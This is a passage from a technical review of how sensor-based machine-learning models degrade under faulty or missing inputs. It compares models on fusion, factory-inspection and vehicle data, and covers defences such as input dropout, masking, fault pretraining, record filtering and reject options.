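The forecasters' ranking on clean data largely held when the simulated fault affected only the observations, but it broke down when the fault also imitated a change in the process, such as a sensor failure that spreads through the system. Zhao and colleagues still scored those forecasts against the original, unchanged future, so a forecaster that correctly followed a real change in the process would have scored badly. These results are therefore weaker evidence about sensor faults alone.

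### Failures just before a disruption

Gupta's study tested four models that use 150 milliseconds of readings from the MAST tokamak to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. A sudden drop in that current is a sign of disruption. The models include an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and a CNN, which is a convolutional network. Gupta trained each model once, on 200 runs of the machine, and tested it on 50 others. The error is scaled so that always predicting the average current would score 1.0.

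| Test | LSTM | Transformer | CNN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.496 | 0.470 | 0.528 | 0.494 |
| First 60% of the window set to zero | 0% | +53% | up to +29% | −1% |
| End of the window set to zero | +212% | +143 to +205% | +68 to +168% | +8 to +37% |
| Half of all readings set to zero at random | +57% | +85% | +201% | +145% |

The LSTM predicted just as well without the beginning of the window, but without the end its error rose to 1.55, much higher than the error from always predicting the average. Losing the last tenth of the window raised the error as much as losing the last half. This is a serious weakness if sensors tend to fail as a disruption approaches.

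The comparison with XGBoost is less direct than it appears in the table. XGBoost receives 142 summary statistics, such as each signal's average, slope and last value, instead of the readings themselves. Gupta imitated the faults by altering some of these statistics instead of damaging the readings and recalculating all the statistics, and describes the resulting estimates for gaps as conservative. XGBoost also did worse than the LSTM when readings disappeared at random, so it was not the more robust model under every fault.

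The increase in error also depended on which channel was removed. Removing the past values of the plasma current raised the LSTM's error by 140 per cent and XGBoost's by 73 per cent. Engineers can calculate this current from other magnetic sensors, and those at the Alcator C-Mod tokamak did so when its main current sensor failed. The models had apparently not learned to do the same. Removing the interferometer and the spectrometer, which were often missing in the training data, raised every model's error by less than 20 per cent. Gupta thinks the models had learned to predict without them, but these two instruments may add little to this prediction.

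Filling the gaps helped only where the remaining readings still contained the information the models needed. When half the readings were missing at random, repeating the last good value returned the errors of the LSTM and the transformer to their levels on clean data. When the last tenth of the window was missing, the same method left the LSTM's error only 1.7 per cent above its clean-data level. With the last fifth missing, the error was 15 per cent above that level, and for longer gaps the method helped little. When the last half was missing, filling it with the training average raised the LSTM's error from 1.55 to 1.88.

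The results for alarms look very different. Gupta raised an alarm whenever the predicted current fell below a set fraction of its average over the run. With intact data, the LSTM gave an alarm before 26 of the 50 disruptions. It gave none when the last quarter of each window was set to zero. Replacing those zeros with the last good value raised the number to 48, and replacing them with the training average raised it to 50.

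All 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so the test could not measure false alarms, and an alarm that sounded all the time would also have scored 100 per cent. Gupta acknowledges this, and also that the alarm threshold was chosen on the same 50 runs to catch as many disruptions as possible. Other results also cast doubt on the perfect score. The windows filled with averages contain less information than the intact ones, yet they produced almost twice as many alarms. Setting half the readings to zero at random did not reduce the number of alarms for any network, which Gupta attributes to false drops in the predicted current. Filling the gap lets the alarm sound again, but it might sound just as often in a safe run.

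Even with intact data, the alarms came on average only 12 to 15 milliseconds before the disruption. A large reactor would need 50 to 100 milliseconds to shut down safely.

### Dim and shrunken images in factory inspection

Production-line cameras can also deliver degraded data, for example when a lamp dims or somebody moves the camera. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) tested detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts in images of five products. The detectors score an image by how much it differs from images of good products. The researchers randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it by 20, 40 or 60 per cent, or shrank its contents by 5, 10 or 15 per cent, none of which adds or removes a part.

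The table gives the AUROC in per cent. For the last column, the researchers scored each of the six altered conditions separately and averaged the results.

| Detector | Intact images | All conditions mixed | One altered condition at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 85.6 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

SALAD and CSAD, the two best detectors on intact images, lost the most performance on degraded ones, and LogSAD overtook both. SALAD could still tell good products from faulty ones fairly well among equally dark images, but all its scores changed with the lighting, so a good product in a dim image could look more suspicious than a faulty one in a bright image. A factory that measured the light could recover much of this loss by setting a separate threshold for each light level. That would help CSAD much less,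 because it had trouble telling good products from faulty ones even among images altered in the same way.

The detector that Efe and Temizel propose fell only from 93.2 to 92.5 per cent on darkened or shrunken images, though it had seen none in training. They altered the images by computer, whereas real dim light also adds sensor noise and uneven shadows. Heavier damage can reduce accuracy much more than mild damage. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) tested a steel-defect classifier that correctly classified 99.3 per cent of clean images, 87.8 per cent of mildly degraded ones and fewer than 40 per cent of more heavily degraded ones.

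### Does accuracy come at the price of robustness?

In each of these comparisons, the most accurate model on clean data was a poor choice under faults in at least one case. Part of the apparent fragility of accurate models comes from measuring robustness as the ratio of error under faults to clean error. Suppose two virtual sensors have clean errors of 2 and 4, and a fault raises both errors to 6. Their ratios are 3 and 1.5, so the more accurate sensor looks half as robust, even though its error is never higher than the other's.

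The arithmetic is only part of the explanation, since ModernTCN on the tyre data and PatchTST on road traffic also had higher errors than their rivals under faults. But more accurate models are not always less robust. In Gupta's study, the CNN had the highest error on clean data and also the lowest average robustness score, just below the transformer's. In the fine-dust task, GRU had the lowest error both with and without faults. A buyer therefore has to compare models' errors on data from the plant in question, under the faults that matter there.

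The studies also found that the harm came mainly from one or two important channels, from the last few readings or from a change in lighting, and that averages over many conditions made it look small. The worst fault differed between studies. Stuck channels did the most damage to the virtual sensors, while random noise usually did the most damage to the fine-dust and wind-turbine forecasts.

### Why tree models may hold up better

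The tree models' ratios make their lead in the virtual-sensor benchmark look larger than it is. xLSTM-Mixer was more accurate than both on clean data and had almost the same error as XGBoost under faults. Still, it is surprising that two older, simpler methods did so well without any preparation for faults.

One possible reason is that a decision tree uses a reading only to check which side of a threshold it falls on. Suppose the true flow on channel 9 is 40 cubic metres an hour and the tree's highest threshold for that flow is 44. The tree then gives the same estimate whether the meter is stuck at 46 or at 460. A linear model that adds 0.1 percentage points for each cubic metre would be off by 0.6 points in the first case and by 42 in the second.

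Some neural networks behave like the linear model when readings leave the range they were trained on. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves this for ReLU networks, a simple type whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Outside the training range, their predictions quickly approach a straight line in any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate how widely this theorem applies, since it holds only for ReLU networks. It does not cover the recurrent networks and transformers in the benchmarks.

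This explanation of the trees' results is a conjecture. Brandt and colleagues attribute the results to assumptions built into tree models but did not test which ones matter. The largest constant offset they used was three standard deviations, so many of the damaged readings stayed within or near the normal range, where a tree's estimate can still jump when a reading crosses a threshold. Researchers could help settle the question by limiting every input to its training range before passing it to a network. If the network then did as well as the trees, extrapolation would be the likely cause of the original difference.

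Gupta offers a different explanation, which is that summary statistics change only moderately when a few readings are wrong. This may be true of the fusion data, but a neural network could use the same statistics, so the advantage need not come from the trees. This explanation cannot account for the virtual-sensor results, because the tree models in those tests received the individual readings.

A tree model does not account for how far a reading lies beyond its last threshold, which is a drawback when the process itself has changed. If the flow on channel 9 really rises to 50, the model treats it like any other flow above 44. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes the related problem that ordinary tree models cannot forecast values beyond the range of their training data.

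Tree-based methods are not robust to every kind of bad data either. In *TabICLv2* (2026), researchers replaced up to half of the training labels in six datasets with random ones. The tree-based methods tended to lose more accuracy than TabICLv2, a pretrained neural network for tabular data.

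## How a model learns to ignore unusable inputs

The models in these tests had only ordinary training, which teaches a model to ignore a channel only if the channel is always useless. Suppose the readings of the storeroom thermometer on channel 20 have variance v and are unrelated to the concentration and the other channels. In a linear model, a weight w on this channel adds w²v to the expected squared error, so the best weight is zero. With n training records, the fitted weight typically differs from zero by about σ/√(nv) because of chance, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's remaining errors. With 210 records, a reading three standard deviations from its mean would then change the concentration estimate by only about 0.2σ.

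The model still gives the flow meter on channel 9 a large weight, so it needs another source of the same information to cope when the meter fails. It also needs either training that includes such failures or a signal that one has occurred.

### Two sensors measuring one signal

Suppose two sensors measure the same signal, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Their random errors are independent, with variance 0.1 for sensor 1 and 0.4 for sensor 2. A linear model estimates the signal as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its expected squared error is

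$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + 0.1\,w_1^2 + 0.4\,w_2^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$1.1\,w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.4\,w_2 = 1,$$

so the weights are 0.741 and 0.185, and the squared error is 0.074. Sensor 2 gets little weight because it adds little while sensor 1 works. If sensor 1 sticks at zero, only 0.185x₂ is left of the estimate, and the error rises to 0.678. A model fitted to sensor 2 alone would use a weight of 0.714 and have an error of 0.286. The inputs contain a usable backup, but the fitted weights barely draw on it.

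Now suppose the engineers blank each sensor in a random 30 per cent of the training records, by setting its reading to zero. Whenever one sensor is present, the other is there only 70 per cent of the time, and the equations become

$$1.1\,w_1 + 0.7\,w_2 = 1, \qquad 0.7\,w_1 + 1.4\,w_2 = 1.$$

The weights are now 0.667 and 0.381. The table gives the expected squared error in several situations. Always predicting zero, the signal's average, would give an error of 1.

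| Model | Both sensors work | Sensor 1 stuck at 0 | Sensor 2 stuck at 0 | Sensor 1 stuck at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain least squares | 0.074 | 0.678 | 0.122 | 5.62 |
| Trained with 30% blanking | 0.105 | 0.441 | 0.156 | 4.44 |
| Separate weights for each set of working sensors | 0.074 | 0.286 | 0.091 | 0.286 |

Training with blanks produces a single set of weights for every situation. Compared with plain least squares, it reduces the error when sensor 1 fails but increases it when both sensors work and even when sensor 2 fails. If sensor 2 never fails, plain least squares has the lower average error unless sensor 1 is stuck at zero more than about 11 per cent of the time. Engineers may still prefer training with blanks if one large error does more harm than many small ones.

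Training with zeros hardly helps when sensor 1 sticks at 3, because the model still multiplies the wrong reading by 0.667. Separate weights avoid both problems, but they require information about which sensor has failed.

### Practice with missing channels

Input dropout applies the same blanking to neural networks. A network can do better than the linear model because it can respond to the pattern of blanks. For example, a channel that shows exactly its average for a whole window has probably failed, and the network can learn to rely on other channels when that happens.

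Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to find a soda can using three laser scanners, one on the robot and two in the room, connected by Wi-Fi. Without the two remote scanners, the trained network did worse than choosing actions at random. The researchers then trained it further, dropping each remote scanner half the time and requiring the network to reproduce its original outputs. After this training, it matched a network built for the robot's own scanner when the remote scanners were missing, and performed almost as well as before when all three worked. Dropping scanners from the start of training had not given good results.

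A more recent controller handles many more sensors. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained it in simulation to shape the plasma in DIII-D, an American tokamak. At the start of each training episode, they blanked each of 114 magnetic channels with probability 0.3 and kept those channels blank until the episode ended. The controller received no mask showing which channels were blank. In simulation, it performed nearly as well as a controller trained specifically for the sensors that were broken at DIII-D, and it also ran on the real machine. DIII-D staff inspect the sensors before each run and set the list of unavailable channels, so this use of the controller does not cover a sensor that starts giving wrong readings during a run.

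Very light dropout may achieve little. Wai, Boyer and Kolemen (2022), in *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, blanked about 1 per cent of the magnetic inputs while training a network to locate the plasma in another tokamak. They then set each of the tokamak's 75 magnetic probes to zero in turn. The median errors for seven measures of the plasma's position and shape rose by factors of 1.8 to 4.2, although they describe the errors as roughly doubled. These figures are averages over the 75 probes, so losing the most important probe may have raised the errors further. In the two-sensor example, blanking 1 per cent of the readings lowers the error after sensor 1 fails only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.661.

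Training a model with one fault can help it handle a related one. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, studied models that control a robot arm from a written instruction and images from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the arm's wrist. For one model, they replaced a camera's image with a black frame in 20 per cent of the training samples. When the scene camera later froze on an old image, the model completed 53.0 per cent of its tasks, up from 2.7 per cent without this training. With a frozen wrist camera, success rose from 0 to 30.0 per cent. Success was about 95 per cent with undamaged cameras, so a frozen camera still caused a large drop.

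Training also cannot replace information that no other input supplies. When the researchers erased the objects from the wrist camera's view, success fell to between 0 and 2.7 per cent, even though the scene camera still showed them. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) also train robots with randomly dropped sensors, as an alternative to recovering missing readings or adapting the controller after a failure.

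### The Bosch fuel-system study

At the car-parts maker Bosch, several algorithms for predicting wear in vehicles had selected much the same few signals, so one broken sensor could distort all their predictions. In *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018) trained networks to use many signals instead. Their data had 149 attributes and 4 million records from different vehicles. The network assigned each record to one of seven fuel-system health states, and the test data came from a different time of year than the training data.

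The researchers trained one network on intact data and seven with between 20 and 140 attributes blanked (set to zero), in steps of 20. With 140 attributes blank in the test, the network trained on intact data was right about half the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common state, which accounts for 47 per cent of the records. The network trained with 80 blank attributes had the best average over all the tests and was still about 85 per cent accurate with 100 attributes blank.

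These networks lost accuracy much sooner when the test replaced readings with random numbers instead of zeros. Training on random numbers worked better. A network trained with 80 random attributes per record was 88 per cent accurate with 40 random attributes in the test. The networks trained on random numbers also worked well on blanks. The researchers attribute this to the random numbers including values at or near zero.

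Shekar and colleagues corrupted a new random subset of attributes in each record. If the same 80 attributes had contained noise in every record, the network would have learned to ignore them and rely on the other 69, just as the virtual sensor ignores channel 20. Because the subset changes, every attribute is noisy in some records and informative in others, so the network has to find other attributes that can substitute for each one.

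The results are probably too favourable for real vehicles. The researchers standardised the data, so a zero in the network's input stood for an average reading. If a flow averages 40 with a standard deviation of 2, a meter stuck at zero would appear as −20. The vehicle also calculates some attributes from other sensors, so one broken sensor could corrupt several attributes together, whereas the researchers chose which attributes to blank independently. They also picked the best amount of blanking by its accuracy on the test data, although the resulting bias may be small with 4 million records and eight networks.

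### Masks, gates and attention

A mask shows the network directly which readings are missing. It adds one input per channel, set to 1 if the reading is valid and 0 if it is not. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) combined a mask with input dropout by dropping whole sensors during training and giving the network the pattern of dropped sensors as an extra input.

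A mask helps only if the model can change how it uses the other channels. In the two-sensor example, adding the mask to the linear model as two more inputs would change nothing, because a random gap doesn't indicate whether the signal is high or low. When sensor 1 fails, the model has to raise the weight on sensor 2 from 0.185 to 0.714. With two sensors, engineers can fit separate weights for each pattern of missing inputs, but twenty channels have more than a million patterns, so a network has to generalise from the ones used in training.

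The plant's software can set the mask when a cable breaks and no reading arrives. To set it for a stuck or drifting meter, the software needs a fault detector. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (2020) describes one for a robot with a camera and a force sensor. If a network cannot reconstruct a sensor's readings well, the system treats them as corrupted and compensates with the other sensors.

Learned gating makes detecting failed sensors part of the prediction network's job. The network computes a weight for each sensor from the current readings, and should give a failed sensor a low weight. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) tests networks that combine sensors in this way, both when the same sensors fail in every example and when the failed sensors change from example to example. It also tests them with more failed sensors than in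 training.

A gate can react only to failures that are visible in the readings. In the two-sensor example, the difference between the readings normally has a standard deviation of 0.71. Suppose the gate treats sensor 1 as faulty when the difference exceeds 1.39 in either direction, which happens in 5 per cent of normal records. It would then detect 91 per cent of the records in which sensor 1 is stuck at 3, but only 24 per cent of those in which it is stuck at 0. The difference alone also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, though a third sensor or the recent history could.

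Transformers use attention, a set of shares that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. After training with black images, Suh and colleagues' robot model gave more attention to the working camera. To test whether this shift explained the model's success, the researchers imposed similar shares on a model trained without black images. That model's success rate with a black scene camera rose only from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for the model trained on black images. Training must have changed more than the attention shares, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can do without a sensor.

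### Pretraining on simulated faults

Engineers can also train a network to repair damaged readings before they train it to make estimates. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, did this with one-second windows of eleven signals from a racing car. They damaged a tenth of the readings, mostly in long stretches of a single channel. They replaced these readings with the channel's average in a third of the windows, added a constant offset of up to three standard deviations in another third, and added noise in the rest.

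The researchers trained the network to reconstruct the original readings, counting only its errors on the damaged parts. To restore a channel that was damaged throughout the window, the network had to learn how that channel relates to the other ten. The researchers then froze this network and trained a small second one to estimate the car's sideways speed from the first network's internal features.

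Performance depended on which faults were used in pretraining. A network pretrained only with averages performed best when a channel was replaced by its average. But when one channel had an offset, it did worse on an unfamiliar track than a network without pretraining. Pretraining with all three faults gave the best results under offsets. It also helped when a channel showed twice its true value, a fault that the pretraining did not include.

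The researchers also tested the method in a modified Lexus driving itself at the limit of its grip. The network estimated the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, which the controller used to drive. When they corrupted a wheel-speed sensor, the car stayed stable with the pretrained network. With a network trained only on intact data, the safety driver had to intervene within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. Faults in the forward-speed sensor made the car unstable even with the pretrained network. Because the other network was never trained on faulty data, the driving test cannot show how much of the pretrained network's advantage came from learning to reconstruct data and how much came from training on faulty data.

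### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for the most harmful small changes to its inputs instead of for particular faults. For each record, a search looks for the change that increases the loss most, with no reading moving by more than a limit ε. The training procedure then fits the model to the altered record:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

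In the two-sensor model, changing both readings by up to ε changes the estimate by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Training against the worst case therefore favours smaller weights, which make the estimate less sensitive to all changes in the readings, including those caused by real changes in the signal.

In the virtual-sensor benchmark of Brandt and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a transformer's degradation ratio on heart-rate data from 1.82 to 1.18 but made the model less accurate both with and without faults. Its clean error rose from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute, and its average error under faults rose from 12.5 to 15.4. On the tyre data, the same method lowered the error under faults from 8.2 to 4.6 degrees and slightly lowered the clean error.

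### How the defences compared

Brandt and colleagues applied three defences to this transformer, called TST. As in the earlier table for this benchmark, the errors are averages over nine datasets, relative to the lowest error any tested model achieved. The last column gives the degradation ratio when a perfect detector finds the faulty channel and the system replaces its values with that channel's training average.

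| Training of TST | Clean error | Error under faults | Degradation ratio | Ratio after detection and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 | 1.718 |
| Input dropout | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 | 1.034 |
| Pretraining on simulated faults | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 | 1.208 |
| Adversarial training | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 | 1.275 |

Pretraining, adversarial training and input dropout all lowered the ratio of error under faults to clean error, but they also raised the clean error by 20 to 33 per cent. Pretraining reduced the error under faults by 11 per cent and adversarial training by 3 per cent, while input dropout increased it by 10 per cent. None of them brought the transformer's error under faults below the 1.202 that XGBoost achieved without any defence.

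Input dropout helped with only some faults. It lowered the ratio for stuck channels from 2.53 to 1.73, but the ratio for noise rose slightly, from 1.84 to 1.89. This fits the two-sensor example, in which training with blanks does little to protect against wrong values. When a detector replaced every wrong value with a blank, the input-dropout model had the lowest ratio on all nine datasets and the lowest average error of any model in the benchmark. A real detector would miss some faults and raise false alarms, so 1.034 is the best case.

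That ratio again does not show that the clean error is high on some data. On the heart-rate data, the model with input dropout had an error of 13.2 beats per minute after replacement. ModernTCN, which had no defence, had a much higher ratio but an error of 8.2 under the same conditions.

Replacing a faulty input with an average can also have side effects. Suh and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of a black scene image with the average representation of normal training images. The robot's success rate rose from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent without retraining, but it displaced another object in 13.3 per cent of attempts, up from 6.7 per cent. They suggest that the model may treat the average as a valid view and act on it.

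On the simulated chemical plant, faults raised the unprotected transformer's average error by only 1 per cent, so the defences had little to improve. Pretraining increased its error on clean data from 0.054 to 0.061 and left it less accurate than the naive predictor on average under faults. The plant's engineers should therefore measure how much faults raise the error before choosing a defence. Brandt and colleagues tested the defences only on this transformer, so the ranking may differ for other models.

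Windmann and colleagues' forecasting benchmark covers seven defences and up to five types of model. No defence consistently improved the clean error, the worst-fault error and the worst-fault ratio across all tasks and types of model. Adversarial training and training with random disturbances reduced the worst-fault ratio most for fine dust and wind power, where noise did the most damage. On road traffic, where stuck and missing readings did the most damage, adversarial training raised the ratio, although it lowered the error itself.

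Training on simulated faults reduced the ratio on road traffic in all three rounds of training. On fine dust and wind power, it helped in some rounds and hurt in others, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that this defence works. Averaging the forecasts of several models lowered both the clean error and the worst-fault error on all four tasks, but only slightly.

Reversible instance normalisation subtracts the mean of each input window, divides by its standard deviation and reverses both steps in the forecast. It lowered the average clean error for the transformer station and road traffic but made models more fragile, raising the worst-fault ratio and the worst-fault error on every task in every round. A likely reason is that faulty readings distort the window's mean and standard deviation, and reversing the normalisation carries this distortion into the forecast.

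### Checking whether a model ignores a channel

Engineers can test directly whether the virtual sensor ignores channel 20. In each of a few hundred held-out records, they replace the channel's whole window and leave the other nineteen channels unchanged. The replacements are windows from other records, the channel's lowest and highest recorded values, the placeholder −1, and values well outside the normal range. The largest change in the estimate shows how far the model depends on the channel. If that change stays within the tolerance, such as 0.2 percentage points, the model ignores the channel for the values and records tested.

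The change in average error is a less sensitive measure, because a useless channel can push some estimates closer to the truth and others further away. Sorokin and colleagues rank their sensors by gradients, which measure how the model responds to a very small change in a reading. A model can be insensitive to small changes and still respond strongly when the reading jumps to −1.

A network may rely on an input it doesn't need. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, trained controllers for simulated walking and swimming robots, then disturbed one position sensor with noise, zeros or a constant value of 5. Their best controller's performance fell rapidly. When they trained it with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor and kept more of its performance under the disturbances. A simple controller that used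 no sensors also moved the robots reasonably well.

The results show that the robots can manage without the sensor, but not that it is uninformative, as Raffin and colleagues call it. Its readings may still have been correlated with useful actions in the original training data, which would be enough for them to influence the model's output. To test whether an input channel is needed, engineers can train a second model without it and compare the two models' errors on held-out data. If the errors are equal but the first model's estimate changes when the channel does, they should use the second model.

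Testers also need to test channels in groups. If two thermometers measure the same pipe, the model may work when either one is lost but fail when both are. Testing each channel alone would then make both thermometers look unnecessary.

### Faults that look normal

A slow drift can get past all of these defences because the readings remain plausible. If sensor 1 in the two-sensor example reads 0.5 too high, the plain model's estimate shifts by 0.37 and its expected squared error almost triples, from 0.074 to 0.211. The difference between the sensors normally has a standard deviation of 0.71, so one pair of readings can't reliably reveal the offset. Averaging 32 independent differences would reduce the standard deviation to 0.125 and make the offset clear. Detecting drift therefore requires a longer history than prediction does, and a second sensor that has not drifted in the same way.

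A frozen reading is also accurate at first. In robot experiments by Suh and colleagues, freezing the wrist image had almost no effect on the direction of movement during the first 20 steps, or one second. By steps 50 to 79, the direction was essentially unrelated to the one the model chose with a working camera. Freezing the image also drove the robot's joints past their speed limits far more often than replacing it with a black image did, because the model kept responding to an outdated scene.

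### Gaps that contain information

A mask can introduce a different error if gaps are related to the quantity that the model estimates. In the earlier example of a flow meter blocked by thick liquid, the concentration was high in 5 per cent of all hours but in 61 per cent of the hours when the meter was out. Suppose the concentration is 12 per cent in the high hours and 10 per cent otherwise. Without other evidence, a model with a mask would learn to estimate 11.2 per cent whenever the meter is out.

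This is the best estimate as long as the thick liquid causes the outages, and it would score well in a held-out test on the same archive. If the plant installs a meter that fails only at random, the average concentration during an outage will be 10.1 per cent, and the model will overestimate it by 1.1 points. The engineers can check for this effect using held-out records from hours when the meter worked. They blank channel 9 in a random selection of these records, set the mask to match and compare the average estimate before and after. A clear rise means that the model estimates a higher concentration because the reading is missing.

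Input dropout weakens this dependence. If the engineers also blank channel 9 in a random 30 per cent of the training records and mark these gaps in the same way, the concentration is high in only 8 per cent of records with a gap. The model would then estimate about 10.2 per cent during an outage, which suits the new meter but is one percentage point too low for the old one. Engineers who expect to keep the old meter can mark real gaps differently from artificial ones, so the model can still learn what a real outage implies about the concentration.

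## Filtering out bad records and declining to predict

If a network switch fails and twelve of the twenty channels stop sending data, the other eight may not contain enough information for a useful estimate, no matter how engineers trained the model. The virtual sensor can then discard the whole record and give no estimate, so the operators have only the last laboratory result. Engineers also discard whole records when they prepare the training data. Either step can make a model look better than it is, because the discarded cases are usually left out of the score.

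### Rule-based and learned filters

Somebody who knows the plant can write a quality filter as a list of rules. For example, the virtual sensor might give no estimate when more than five channels are missing, when a temperature is physically impossible or when the feed pump is off. Operators can see which rule a record broke, and this often helps them find the fault. But the rules cover only the problems their author thought of.

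Such rules are hard to write for images, so developers train a second model to assess image quality. Saastamoinen (2022), in *A Deep Learning Model for Filtering Unusable Visual Data*, built one for a stainless-steel plant. Cameras there take about a million pictures of the steel strip a day, and an existing model checks them for defects. Some pictures are too dark to show the surface, and reflections hide it in others. Saastamoinen sorted 2,056 pictures by hand as good, dim or reflecting and trained a network on 80 per cent of them. The network classified 96.1 per cent of the remaining pictures correctly, or 96.5 per cent when the training set also included flipped, cropped and enlarged copies.

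The network may well be less accurate on new coils of steel. The training and validation pictures came from the same few coils, pictures of one coil look alike, and the bad pictures are concentrated on particular coils. As with the bearings, the network could do well by recognising the coil, and only a test on whole held-out coils would rule this out.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many pictures of defective steel the filter throws away, which matters most to the plant. Discarding a picture of a hole may let the defect reach a customer, while discarding one of sound steel does no harm. Dark pigment on the steel is easy to confuse with poor light. Saastamoinen also noticed that pictures of folded coils often had reflections, so a filter against reflections probably discards folded steel more often than flat steel.

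The thesis rejects manual review of doubtful pictures as too expensive, but checking a random sample of the discarded pictures would cost much less. If staff checked a random sample of 300 and found no visible defects, the rule of three would put the share of discarded pictures with a visible defect below about 1 per cent.

### Filtering the training records

Fraunhofer IPK, a German research institute, used fixed cameras at workstations to collect about 200,000 images during normal work, to train a system that identifies used car parts. Many images showed hands or coffee cups, cropped or shadowed parts, or only the empty table. The researchers concluded that such images could harm the training, because the model was being trained to recognise parts that were hidden or missing.

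Engineers should judge a record by whether its label is correct and whether it could occur in use, rather than by how tidy it looks. An image of an empty table labelled as an alternator has a wrong label and should be removed. An image of an alternator with a hand at its edge has the right label, and the model needs some images like it if hands will also appear in front of the camera in use.

Filters based on unusual values tend to remove rare but valid records. Suppose the virtual sensor's engineers delete every training record in which a channel is more than three standard deviations from its mean. This removes 1 per cent of the records from normal operation, but 60 per cent of those from upsets, when temperatures and flows do move that far. If upsets make up 2 per cent of the records, the filter removes only 2.2 per cent of the data but reduces the share of upsets to 0.8 per cent. If the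 engineers filter the test set in the same way, it will also contain few upsets, so the score will hardly reflect any loss of accuracy on them.

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) measured what filtering discards at two factories, where models inspected the printing on popsicle sticks and the condition of glass bottles. Both models' performance had deteriorated after installation. The researchers retrained them on recent pictures, using each model's own predictions as labels to avoid labelling by hand. A wrong prediction would become a wrong label, so they first discarded pictures on which the model had low confidence, then those that looked unlike the original training data. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

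| Product and filter | Pictures kept (%) | Wrong labels among those kept (%) | Correctly labelled pictures lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks, no filter | 100 | 24 | 0 |
| Sticks, confidence only | 82 | 20 | 14 |
| Sticks, both filters | 59 | 15 | 34 |
| Bottles, no filter | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Bottles, confidence only | 96 | 32 | 3 |
| Bottles, both filters | 37 | 15 | 53 |

Using both filters halved the share of wrong labels for the bottles, but it also discarded more than half of the correctly labelled pictures. Retraining on the filtered pictures still raised the F1 score on the recent pictures, from 45.8 to 59.7 per cent for the sticks and from 76.6 to 79.1 per cent for the bottles. Retraining without a filter gave 48.8 per cent for the sticks and 71.4 per cent for the bottles. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the pictures used for scoring included those used for retraining.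 On the older validation pictures, retraining on the filtered pictures lowered the stick model's score from 93.2 to 88.0 per cent.

Part of the problem with the bottles was a new defect, an open mark on the body. The original model's classifications of it were close to random, and the filters discarded most of these pictures. This kept wrong labels out of the training set, but it also removed the examples a model needed to learn the defect. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that further rounds of retraining would not solve this. Someone has to go through the discarded pictures and label the new defect by hand.

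### Chow's rule and the curve of error against coverage

A reject option is a rule by which a system declines to predict on some inputs. Researchers have studied it since at least 1970, when Chow worked out when declining is the cheaper choice. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs C_e and declining costs C_r. If the most probable class has probability p, predicting it costs (1 − p)C_e on average, so the system should decline when

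$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

If a wrong verdict on a part costs 50 euros and a manual inspection costs 2, the system should decline whenever p, the probability that its verdict is correct, is below 0.96. This threshold follows from Chow's rule, which gives the lowest expected cost as long as the probabilities are right. The virtual sensor should decline when the expected squared error of its estimate is larger than that of the last laboratory result, which the operators would use instead.

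Many models produce a confidence score but no reliable probability, and many plants don't know their costs exactly. Developers then vary the threshold and record two quantities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, define them with a function g(x) that is 1 if the system accepts the input and 0 if it declines:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{P}(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{E}[L(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1].$$

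Coverage is the share of inputs that get a prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

Earlier systems mostly declined to predict when a finished model's confidence fell below a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead trained one network both to predict and to decline. Its loss counts errors only on accepted cases and adds a penalty if coverage, the share of cases accepted, falls below a target. During training, an extra output predicts every case, so the network still learns from the cases it will decline. The table gives the error in per cent on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

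| Coverage (%) | SelectiveNet | Threshold on the highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 90 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 80 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 70 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

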